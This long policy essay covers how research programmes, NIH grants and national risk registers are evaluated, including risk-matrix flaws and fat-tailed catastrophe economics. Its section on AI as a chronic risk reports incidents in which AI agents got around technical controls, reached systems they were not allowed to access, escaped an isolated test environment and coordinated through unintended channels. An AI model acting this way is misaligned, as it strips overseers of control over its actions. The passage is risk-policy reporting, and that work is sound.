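Partial success is easy to overlook when estimating the benefits of research. The lighting panel in the National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase One)* (2005) estimated that with $50 million a year, the Department of Energy had a 40% chance of reaching its top goal of 150 lumens per watt and a 90% chance of reaching at least 100. But the panel calculated the benefits of this budget using only the top goal, which ignored the 50% chance of a smaller success. For a budget of $25 million a year, it used the easier goal, so the programme seemed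 worth more with half the money.

The panels repeated their estimates for three possible futures, which gave these economic benefits:

| Programme | Cost to complete | Official forecast | High oil and gas prices | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | $75m | $534m | $950m | $550m |
| Natural gas exploration | $140m | $220m | $590m | $300m |
| Small local power systems | $205m | $57m | $46m | $64m |
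| Hybrid vehicles | $567m | $5.9–7.2bn | $27.5–28.2bn | $7.3–8.5bn |
| Turning coal into gas for power plants | $750m | $6.4–7.8bn | $7–47bn | – |
| Carbon capture and storage | $875m | – | – | $3.5bn |

The Council discouraged panels from assigning probabilities to the three futures and combining them. It preferred to let readers concentrate on the futures they found likely or important. But anyone deciding whether to fund carbon capture has to make a judgement about carbon prices. If the technology is worth $3.5 billion with a carbon price and nothing otherwise, the programme breaks even when the chance of a carbon price is about 25%. Stating that figure would help officials who disagree about climate policy see whether they also disagree about the research.

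Dividing benefits by costs would put hybrid vehicles well ahead of chemicals, but the National Research Council warned against giving extra money to whichever programme has the highest ratio. Extra money should go where the marginal return is highest, and a panel can estimate that return by redrawing the tree with a larger budget. Several panels thought their programmes had very little chance of meeting their goals on time, in some cases because the budgets were too small. An underfunded programme could have a poor ratio at its current budget but gain a lot from an increase.

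### Correlated bets and early stopping

The Council also found that one technology's success can change the value of another, and it had no method yet for valuing a whole portfolio. An example shows why adding up separate estimates isn't enough. Two research projects each cost $10 million and have a 50% chance of success. A working technology would be worth $100 million. On its own, either project would have an expected net value of $40 million.

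Suppose the projects are developing rival batteries, and a second success would add nothing to the first. They will succeed or fail together if both depend on the same unproven material, but their chances of success may be independent if they use different materials.

| | Chance that at least one works | Chance that both work | Net value if one is enough | Net value if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
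| Succeed or fail together | 50% | 50% | $30m | $30m |
| Independent | 75% | 25% | $55m | $5m |

Adding a battery that uses the same material reduces the portfolio's value from $40 million to $30 million, because it costs $10 million and adds no benefit. An independent battery would instead raise the value to $55 million.

The last column shows the opposite case, where the two technologies are useless apart. The Council's example is hydrogen filling stations, which have little value unless hydrogen cars also succeed. Independent risks are then a disadvantage, because either failure ruins the result. If neither technology affects the other's value, their benefits add up, and correlation doesn't change the expected total. It matters only to a funder who wants to avoid a year in which everything fails.

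Projects with the same expected value can also differ in whether the funder can stop them early. Suppose a project costs $40 million and would be worth $100 million if it succeeded. One version requires the whole sum at the start. The other begins with a $5 million test that shows whether the technology will work, and the funder pays the remaining $35 million only if the result is positive.

| Chance of success | Pay $40m at the start | Pay $5m, then decide |
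|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10m | $27.5m |
| 20% | −$20m | $8m |

The right to stop is worth $17.5 million in the first row and $28 million in the second, where failure is more likely. It makes the long shot worth funding when it otherwise would not be. This is the value of information again, applied to choosing projects, so a less reliable test would be worth less.

All of this depends on the funder being willing to stop the project. A public agency may find it hard to stop once the project employs people and has supporters in Congress. Ballreich and colleagues suggest that scientists who have spent their careers on a disease may lobby to keep its funding. If a funder will probably continue whatever the test result, the project should be judged as if all the money were committed from the start.

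### Whether review scores predict results

Most funders choose individual grants by peer review, without calculating burden or drawing decision trees. At NIH, a committee of scientists scores each application, and NIH converts the score to a percentile, with 0 the best. In the period researchers have studied, each NIH institute generally funded applications in order of percentile until its money ran out. The worst percentile that still gets funded is called the payline, and in recent years it has seldom been above 20.

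Economists who examined 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 found that reviewers' scores predicted a grant's results to some extent. Among grants in the same field and year whose lead scientists had similar records, a score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work. Reviewers therefore seem to notice something in a proposal that isn't visible in the applicant's CV.

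Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of those grants had scores too poor to be funded today. They re-analysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better and found that the score accounted for only about 1% of the variance in citations. If NIH could have funded only half of these grants and had chosen by score, a grant in the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if NIH had chosen at random. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

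The two results are compatible. Citations vary widely, with an average of 291 per grant and a median of 116, so even a useful score can explain little about any single grant. Fang and colleagues' fitted line falls by 9.6 citations for each point the score worsens, or 96 over ten points, which is a lot for an agency that funds thousands of grants. But the line probably overstates the reviewers' skill, because older grants tended to have worse scores and scientists cited each other less in those years. Most of the clear difference was also at the top, among grants with scores of 2 or better.

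Both analyses cover only applications that won funding, so neither can show how well the rejected ones would have done. Both also measure success mainly by publications and citations, which are only indirectly related to better health.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and let a lottery choose among them. An agency that can fund 10% would then pick grants with an average score of about 10 instead of 5. At the earlier estimate of 15% fewer citations per ten points, those grants would produce about 8% fewer citations. Reviewers would still have to find the top fifth, but they would no longer have to make fine distinctions within it. This looks reasonable for small grants, where reviewing is a large part of the total cost, and less so for large ones.

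New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a lottery for its Explorer Grants. In 2022 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began a trial of partial lotteries for its small grants. Such trials can soon show whether different people apply and how much time reviewers save, but comparing the quality of the research takes years. Lotteries make that later evaluation easier because they create two similar groups of applicants, one with grants and one without.

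### What NIH grants produce

Without a lottery, it is hard to tell what grants achieve. If the best-funded fields produce the most patents, that may be because NIH funds fields that were about to advance anyway. Azoulay and colleagues addressed this problem by looking at applications just above and below the payline, where winning is largely luck. Suppose two fields each have ten applications close to the line, and NIH funds seven in one and three in the other. The first field has received a small windfall, and the researchers could check whether companies later took out more patents in fields with windfalls.

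An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a field led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. The figure counts all related patents, including those that don't cite NIH research, so it allows for the possibility that public money merely replaces private research. It doesn't show how much the patents improved health, since many patents never lead to a treatment.

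The effect of the next dollar became a pressing question in 2025, when the Trump administration proposed cutting NIH's budget from about $48 billion to $27 billion for 2026 (ITIF, *How NIH-Funded Science Supports US Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, 2025). By May 2025, NIH had reportedly terminated more than 2,100 grants worth about $9.5 billion. AAMC, the association of US medical schools, calculated that NIH had awarded almost $5 billion less in research grants in the year to June 2025 than in the year before.

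Azoulay and three co-authors then asked what would have happened if NIH had been 40% smaller from 1980 to 2007. They used its old priority lists to find the grants that would not have been funded. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that, of 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023, 51.4% had a patent that cited research from at least one of those grants.

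That figure does not mean that half the drugs would have been lost. Suppose 40% of NIH-funded papers came from the threatened grants. If a drug's patents cited four NIH-funded papers at random, there would be an 87% chance that at least one came from a threatened grant, even if none of the four was essential. For 11.7% of the drugs, threatened research made up at least a quarter of the citations, which is stronger evidence of dependence but not proof. On the other hand, the researchers counted only small-molecule drugs and left out indirect influence through later research.

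Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* reports that the drugs linked to threatened grants were no less valuable than the others, which may be the study's most useful finding for setting a budget. If reviewers could rank proposals accurately, the lowest-ranked grants should have contributed least. The result fits Fang and colleagues' view that reviewers can't do this, and it suggests that a budget cut would lose more than the priority lists imply.

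The Congressional Budget Office estimated the effect of a smaller cut, a permanent 10% reduction that fell on early-stage research outside NIH's own laboratories. It projected that the number of new drugs entering human trials would eventually fall by 4.5%, but that the full effect would take 12 years to appear. Clinical Leader (2026) reports this estimate and adds that Congress rejected the largest of the proposed cuts in February 2026.

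Rejecting the cuts doesn't undo the 2025 terminations. In the example above, stopping a project early saves money because a test has shown that it will fail. A funder that cancels a promising grant halfway through without such evidence saves the remaining cost but may lose most of the value of what it has already spent.

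## National risk registers

A government preparing for emergencies has to compare hazards such as floods, cyber attacks and pandemics, most of which won't happen in any given year. Many governments list these hazards in a national risk register. The UK has published one since 2008, based on its classified National Security Risk Assessment. The newest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out in July 2026 and is written for emergency planners and businesses. Of its 95 risks, 87 stand alone and 8 are linked scenarios.

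### How the UK scores a risk

Every risk has an owner, usually a government department. The scoring goes roughly like this:

1. The owner describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the hazard after setting aside highly unlikely extremes.
2. It estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For terrorism and other malicious acts the period is two years, because these threats change faster.
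3. It scores the harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international relations. These scores are combined into one.
4. Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the results.
5. The government plots each risk on a grid, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other.

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) gives the scales, including these examples for impact:

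| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The likelihood bands are the same in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The impact bands also seem unchanged, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "moderate" impact in the new edition as up to 200 deaths and hundreds of millions of pounds.

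One of the risks added in 2026 is a cyber attack on a water company. In the scenario, an attacker plants destructive software and the company loses control of its systems, which take months to repair. The government puts the likelihood at 5–25%, which scores 4, and rates the impact as moderate, which scores 3. No one has good statistics on such attacks. For malicious risks, officials assess the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, and convert their judgement into a percentage.

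The labels for likelihoods can be confusing. A 5–25% likelihood is "high" in the guide but "highly unlikely" in the intelligence agencies' standard vocabulary, which the register also uses.

### What the scales hide

The top band for deaths has no upper limit, and the bottom band for likelihood includes everything rarer than about once in 2,500 years. Here are four invented hazards, scored on deaths alone:

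| Hazard | Chance in five years | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 |
| B | 20% | 2,000 | 4 | 5 | 400 |
| C | 20% | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 200 |
| D | 0.1% | 2,000 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

A and D are in the same box, although A's expected loss is 500 times D's. B has the same impact score as A and a much higher likelihood score, so anyone reading the grid would put B first, even though A has 2.5 times as many expected deaths as B.

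The same thing happens with real entries. The 2023 edition put deaths in a severe pandemic at up to 840,000. The government now gives a pandemic a 5–25% likelihood, which implies 42,000 to 210,000 expected deaths over five years. The cyber attack on a water company has the same likelihood score and an impact score only two points lower, but if its deaths are in the moderate band, the expected number is between 2 and 50.

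Excluding extreme scenarios hides more of the risk. Suppose a hazard has a 5% chance of killing 2,000 people (100 expected deaths) and a 0.1% chance of killing 500,000 (500 expected deaths). If the risk owner treats the second scenario as too unlikely for a reasonable worst case, the grid omits five sixths of the expected loss. For hazards with fat tails, the omitted part can be most of the expected loss.

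The two time periods also make scores less comparable than they look. A 5% chance is about 2.5% a year over two years but about 1% a year over five, so a terrorist attack and a storm with the same percentage are not equally likely to happen next year.

Scores can change a lot between editions. The loss of drinking water had an impact score of 1 in the 2025 edition and has a 5 in 2026, the same as a pandemic. The government attributes the change to further analysis, which found much worse effects on essential services than expected. On the scale for deaths, a four-point increase represents about 600 times as many deaths. Each entry in the full register has a confidence rating and lines showing the uncertainty around its position, but the summary grid shows only the position.

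The scores mainly measure harm within the UK, even for events abroad. In the 2025 edition, a nuclear miscalculation between other countries scored 4 for impact, lower than a failure of the national electricity grid. This approach is reasonable for planning British emergency services, but it would be a poor guide to how much the world should spend on preventing nuclear war.

### Cox's proofs about risk matrices

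Companies and armed forces widely use grids of this kind, called risk matrices. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, often less than 10%. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Risk matrices perform worst when likely hazards tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare, a pattern that is quite common according to the blog Eight to Late (2009). Suppose likelihood *p* and severity *s* both run from 0 to 1, and every hazard on the list has *p* + *s* = 0.75. A matrix with four boxes, divided at 0.5, rates a hazard "low" if both numbers are below 0.5 and "medium" if one is above.

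| Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Expected loss (*p* × *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | Medium | 0.035 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | Medium | 0.035 |

The pattern holds beyond the three examples. The expected loss is *p* × (0.75 − *p*), which is above 0.125 when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.5 and below 0.125 everywhere else. The matrix rates exactly the hazards in that middle range "low". Every "low" hazard therefore has a higher expected loss than every "medium" one, and ranking them by coin toss would be more accurate than using the matrix.

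Cox then set a minimum condition for a useful matrix, called weak consistency, which is that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. This means a top-category box can never share an edge with a bottom-category box. Two hazards just either side of such an edge would be almost equal, so making the "low" one slightly more severe or more likely along that edge would make it the larger. A matrix therefore needs intermediate boxes between "high" and "low", and in a small matrix these take up much of the space.

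The UK's scales are better than the ones in the example because they are logarithmic. Each step in likelihood or deaths is a factor of five. Outside the open-ended bands, adding the two scores gives a fair guide to expected deaths, and a hazard whose total is at least two points higher always has more expected deaths. Many organisations multiply the scores instead, which gives a less reliable guide. A hazard with scores of 1 and 5 then gets 5 points and one with scores of 3 and 3 gets 9, though their expected deaths may be the same.

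Economic costs fit less well, because each step on the cost scale is a factor of ten. Among hazards with the same total, the expected cost doubles with each step towards rarer and costlier disasters, so the total underrates them. No label could be right for the box with the lowest likelihood and the highest impact, because it contains both hazard A and hazard D.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested Cox's worst case on the risk of infection from blood transfusions, where the more frequent infections were less severe. They confirmed the problem but found that its practical scope was limited with real data, and they advised using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts Cox's list of flaws but finds matrices effective for getting timely results in a workshop. People especially recommend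 matrices when there is little or no data, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes, but errors are also hardest to notice in those cases.

### Preparation and budgets

The best defence of the register is that it was meant for emergency planning, not for dividing a budget. It describes a representative set of emergencies so that planners can prepare for the consequences that many of them share, such as mass casualties or a loss of power. A planner who needs to know how many hospital beds a bad flood would require has little use for an expected loss. Leaving out extremes also makes sense for this purpose, since a local council can't do much about a disaster that kills a tenth of the population.

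This is a good answer to most of the criticism, but the government doesn't always stick to it. The 2026 guide says the common scales let readers "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions", although the open-ended bands prevent accurate comparison. Even a perfect ranking of threats wouldn't show what a remedy costs or how much of the risk it would remove, which was Williams's complaint about ranking diseases by burden.

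Cox (2009) showed in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that ranking can fail even when the items ranked are remedies. Suppose a ministry can afford two of three measures. A reserve of generators would save 10 lives, a second power reserve 9, and a flood barrier 6. If the ministry works down the list, it buys both reserves. But if the reserves protect many of the same people, together they may save only 11 lives, while the generators and the barrier would save 16. Ranking and choosing the best set give the same answer only when the measures don't overlap like this.

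Switzerland's register is closer to what a finance ministry could use. In *Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2020*, the country's civil protection office converted the damage from 44 hazards into Swiss francs and plotted the accidents and natural hazards by how often they are likely to happen. For those, a reader can multiply damage by frequency to get an expected loss. A long electricity shortage, an influenza pandemic and a failure of the mobile phone network were among the biggest risks.

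The Swiss method requires putting a monetary value on each kind of harm, which raises the usual disputes about valuing lives. It also rates attacks by plausibility instead of frequency, and it compares hazards using a "major" scenario and leaves out a more extreme one. Using this method would therefore remove the open-ended top band, but the extreme scenarios would still be missing.

### Planning for the wrong pandemic

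The UK's register included a pandemic long before Covid-19. In the 2017 edition, the worst case for influenza was up to half the population falling ill and 750,000 deaths. A separate entry for new infectious diseases, the category Covid-19 belonged to, listed several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 deaths. By the end of 2023, more than 235,000 deaths in the UK had involved Covid-19, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

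The official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, compared the worst-case scenarios from 2014, 2016 and 2019. Its *Module 1* report (2024) concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. A summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents NHS hospitals and other services, reports five major flaws in how the government assessed risk. Two of these were that it relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and that planners concentrated on coping with the disease's effects and gave too little thought to stopping its spread.

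Planning for one scenario per hazard fixes the kind of emergency as well as its size, and for Covid-19 the kind mattered more. The worst case for new infectious diseases was too small by a factor of more than 2,000, but the government also had plans for an influenza scenario three times as deadly as Covid-19 turned out to be. Those plans assumed that a new influenza would spread too fast to stop, so they included little preparation for mass testing, contact tracing or a long lockdown.

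The government says it now uses varied scenarios where appropriate. It no longer bases its pandemic entry on influenza, and the 2026 guide highlights "disease X", an unknown pathogen that causes illness in up to half the population. Hallett also wanted the Cabinet Office to replace individual departments as the lead for emergencies, at least those that affect the whole country. A health department is better placed to estimate infections than to judge the effects of closing schools.

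A House of Lords committee had made some similar criticisms in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It found the government's risk assessment too secretive and its horizon of about two years too short. It thought that officials paid too little attention to how one emergency can set off another and that judging risks by likelihood led them to neglect rare catastrophes. It wanted more emphasis on how vulnerable the country was.

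The government has since lengthened the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards, and it published far more detail in 2023. Jarvis (2026) told Parliament in *National Security* that the government also encourages officials to identify linked and compound risks at every update. But likelihood is still one of the two axes, and five years is still a short horizon for a growing danger.

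### AI as a chronic risk

The register covers only what the government calls acute risks, meaning discrete events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, gradually erode the economy, security or the country's way of life. The register included both kinds until 2020. The government then moved the chronic ones out, arguing that estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems that are continuous and affect many systems at once.

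Chronic risks can be as large as acute ones. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) cites 7,600 deaths a year in the UK from resistant infections, and a cost of at least £37 billion a year from serious and organised crime. Either figure would reach the top band on its scale if it came from a single event. But chronic risks are not on the grid, so readers cannot use it to compare them with floods or power cuts.

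The UK government has classed AI as a chronic risk since 2023. In 2025 it published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks under seven themes and puts AI under technology and cyber security. Each entry describes the current evidence, possible futures, links to other risks and examples of ways to reduce the harm, but gives no likelihood or impact scores. The entry on end-to-end encryption is missing because the government was still reviewing it.

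The document recommends workshops instead of scores. Participants pick several chronic risks, imagine how they might combine, and trace the consequences over 20 years or more. The worked example combines AI with cyber crime and a skills shortage, so that criminals use AI to design ransomware and companies can't find enough people to defend against it. The document tells participants not to reject any idea as too improbable at first, but also to avoid "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives", because the future will probably be a mixture of good and bad. That advice is sensible for most planning, but dystopian cases may account for most of the expected loss from AI.

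In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) did not say whether it would. He said that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department's own AI risk register included loss of control.

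When the new edition appeared in July, Defence Online (2026) counted seven added risks, including interference in democracy, digital failures and attacks on data infrastructure, but not loss of control over AI. AI appears mainly as something that makes other hazards worse. For instance, it can automate cyber attacks and make them faster and easier to launch. Risk owners must also show how chronic risks, including AI, affect each acute risk. This approach works for a criminal who uses AI, but works badly for an emergency that begins with the AI system itself, because the register has no acute risk of that kind for AI to worsen.

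Several small incidents of that kind became public over the summer. The AI minister's September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), describes AI agents that got around technical controls and reached real computer systems they were not supposed to access. One exploited an unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated through unintended channels for several days. All of these incidents happened in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan says standard security measures and monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

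The government has since begun to prepare for something more serious, committing £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026).

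An event that needs its own emergency response team is an acute risk under the government's definition. The chronic entry for AI also makes sense, because much of the harm may still be gradual, such as misinformation or lost jobs. The government already lists the long-term trend of climate change as a chronic risk and scores heatwaves and floods as acute risks on the grid. It could handle AI the same way, with an acute scenario for agents that escape control.

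The government already scores terrorist and cyber attacks by judging intent, capability and vulnerability. It could judge AI agents in a similar way and give a wide range to show its low confidence, which would answer the objection that any percentage for such a scenario would be a guess. Deciding what the scenario should contain is harder. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the UK has not defined which harms from AI are unacceptable or how much risk it is willing to take. Until it does, officials could score an outage caused by runaway agents and leave out the catastrophic versions as too unlikely.

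### RAND's assessment for the US government

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess dangers that could set back human civilisation. The agencies commissioned the RAND Corporation to help. Henry Willis, whose earlier study of border checks used break-even analysis, led the work. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, came out in October 2024.

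RAND's assessment covers six threats: nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and AI. RAND judged that human activity was increasing the risk from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, but that the risk from asteroids and volcanoes was not growing. Like the UK, it treated AI partly as an amplifier of the other threats. It also judged that AI could cause a catastrophe itself, by making economic and political systems fail or by causing humans to lose control of their future.

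RAND's assessment therefore includes the cases that a reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out, but they are still hard to compare. Craters and volcanic deposits give scientists some idea of how often the natural disasters happen. AI has no such record, and RAND described its risk in words, without a probability that could be multiplied by a loss. The assessment is also going out of date quickly. RAND finished it before the AI agents in Narayan's statement existed, and the Act requires a new report only every ten years, whereas the UK now updates its own assessment as evidence comes in.

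## Catastrophic tails in benefit-cost analysis

National risk registers leave out the most extreme version of each hazard. Benefit-cost analysis has to include it, because an expected loss covers every possible outcome, however unlikely. This causes no trouble for most hazards, but for a few, the rarest outcomes make up most of the expected loss, and economists disagree about how far anyone can then rely on that figure.

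### Thin and fat tails

The worse a disaster is, the rarer it usually is. What matters for the average is how fast the chance falls. Here are two invented hazards:

| Deaths | Hazard A: chance a year | Expected deaths | Hazard B: chance a year | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 2% | 200 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 0.4% | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.1 | 0.08% | 800 |
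| Total | | 210 | | 1,500 |

Hazard A has a thin tail. The probability of a disaster falls faster and faster as the death toll rises, so leaving out the last row would barely change the total. Hazard B has a fat tail. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster only five times rarer, and the last row accounts for more than half the total. Another row, for ten million deaths, would add 1,600 to the total and more than double it.

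Earthquake sizes have a fat-tailed distribution, unlike people's heights, which have a thin-tailed one. The earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011 was six times larger than any measured there before. According to *Once In A Centillion Years* in Chicago Policy Review, if earthquakes varied the way heights do, an earthquake that large would have been like meeting a woman 20 feet tall.

People often can't tell from ordinary experience which kind of tail a hazard has. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, drew two probability curves for how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled, chosen to agree at 3°C and 4.5°C.

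| Warming of at least | Chance, fat tail | Chance, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The chances of 10°C differ by a factor of 20,000, though a scientist with good evidence only up to 4.5°C could not choose between the curves. (The evidence has improved since. In 2021 the UN's climate science panel put the very likely range at 2 to 5°C.)

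A fat tail in temperature affects the result only if extreme heat also does extreme damage. In the best-known economic model of the time, warming of 10°C reduced world output by 19%. If that warming came after two centuries of 2% annual growth, people would be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman found this hard to believe, since warming of 11 or 12°C would expose more than half of today's population to occasional heat that kills within hours. He added that the model's creator never meant the formula for such temperatures. In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (2018), the economist John Quiggin attributes around half or more of the expected loss from climate change to the tail.

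### Posner's price for extinction

Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, tried to apply ordinary benefit-cost analysis to the end of the world in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). *The Big One*, a review of the book (Parson 2007), lists the four dangers Posner chose: asteroids, climate change, bioterrorism and a particle accelerator accident.

The accelerator was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. The scare began on the letters page of Scientific American, where a reader asked whether the machine might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that idea but mentioned "strangelets", hypothetical specks of matter that might convert everything they touched into the same kind of matter. A team of physicists then reviewed the question for the laboratory and concluded that any strangelet would vanish too quickly to do harm.

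Posner assumed a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster each year and priced human extinction at $600 trillion:

Expected loss = $600 trillion ÷ 10,000,000 = $60 million a year

The expected loss is a cost to weigh against the value of the physics. The catastrophe is priced at only $100,000 for each of the 6 billion people then alive, even if none of that amount covers future generations. At the roughly $10 million that US agencies use for the value of a statistical life, the expected loss would be $6 billion a year, about ten times the collider's construction cost.

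The probability is the less reliable number. The Harvard Crimson, which expressed the same risk as 600 deaths, asked the university's experimental physicists about the calculation, and they unanimously rejected it. Cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. But such reassurances can be incomplete. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) objected that one team's upper limit on the chance of disaster, 1 in 50 million, is still too high, because with 6 billion people alive it allows up to 120 expected deaths. That figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true figure may well be zero.

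The physicists may also have made a mistake. Suppose they calculate a risk of one in a trillion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that their theory or arithmetic is wrong, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is about 1 in 10 million, which happens to be Posner's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. When a calculated probability is very small, the quality of the argument behind it can matter more than the number. Nobody can measure the chance of a mistake or the chance of disaster given one.

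### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, thought the difficulty went deeper than rough numbers. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved that under certain conditions the expected loss has no finite value at all. He called the result the dismal theorem. It needs four premises:

1. Society judges policies by expected utility, which is the well-being people get from what they consume, averaged over every possible outcome.
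2. Utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.
3. Nothing stops a catastrophe from pushing consumption arbitrarily close to zero.
4. Nobody knows how widely future outcomes are spread. People have to learn this from limited evidence, and nothing they knew beforehand rules out a very wide spread.

Economists usually write utility as

*U*(*C*) = *C*^(1 − *η*) ÷ (1 − *η*)

where *C* is consumption and *η* measures aversion to risk. When *η* is 2, a common choice, utility is simply −1 ÷ *C*. Setting today's consumption at 1, utility is −1 now, −10 if consumption falls to a tenth and −1,000 if it falls to a thousandth.

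The fat tail comes from the fourth premise. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with a known centre but an unknown width, and we have observed five of them. If the true width equalled the observed width, an outcome six standard deviations below the centre would have a 1 in 1 billion chance. But five observations can easily understate the width. Averaging over all the widths that fit the evidence, with a standard neutral prior, raises the chance to about 1 in 1,100. After 100 observations it is about 1 in 60 million, still 16 times the bell curve's figure. More evidence thins the tail, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

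Weitzman's model treats the growth of consumption, measured by its logarithm, as uncertain. The fat tail therefore applies to the number of times consumption is divided by ten, which makes extreme poverty far more likely than a fat tail in consumption itself would. The hypothetical probabilities below show what happens when *η* is 2.

| Consumption divided by | Loss of utility (about) | Chance, fat tail | Chance × loss | Chance, thin tail | Chance × loss |
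|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.06% | 0.06 | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.004% | 0.4 | 10^−17 | 10^−13 |
| 10 billion | 10 billion | 0.0001% | 10,000 | 10^−101 | 10^−91 |

With the thin tail, each worse outcome adds less to the total than the one before, and the total converges. With the fat tail, the contributions shrink at first but then grow without limit, because the probability falls only as a power of the number of tenfold drops, while the harm is multiplied by ten with each drop.

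Weitzman proved that one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption would be worth an infinite amount today. Discounting doesn't change this, because an infinite loss divided by any finite number is still infinite.

He considered the infinity a distraction and did not conclude that the world should spend everything it has on climate policy. An analyst can easily remove the infinity by cutting off the tail, but the result may then depend mainly on where the cut falls.

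### Where to cut off the losses

William Nordhaus, who built the climate model that put the cost of 10°C of warming at 19%, thought the theorem's assumptions were too special to overturn ordinary benefit-cost analysis. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagined that deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 10^−20 or far smaller. Societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them is prohibitively expensive, so he preferred to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

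Nordhaus also asked how fat the tail is. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of today's level is proportional to *c*^*k*, so that a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Expected utility is then finite as long as *η* is less than *k* + 1. To estimate *k*, Nordhaus looked at ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The largest was Liberia's fall of 89% between 1984 and 1994, during its civil war. With a *k* of 3, the expected loss would be infinite only if *η* were at least 4, which he considered higher than people's behaviour suggests.

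This evidence is less reassuring than he made it sound. His estimate of *k* for the worst collapses was about 2.4, which lowers the critical value of *η* to 3.4, within the range of 2 to 5 that financial economists often use. Liberia could also still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, which would be impossible in a global collapse. A few decades of national disasters are also the kind of limited evidence that Weitzman was worried about.

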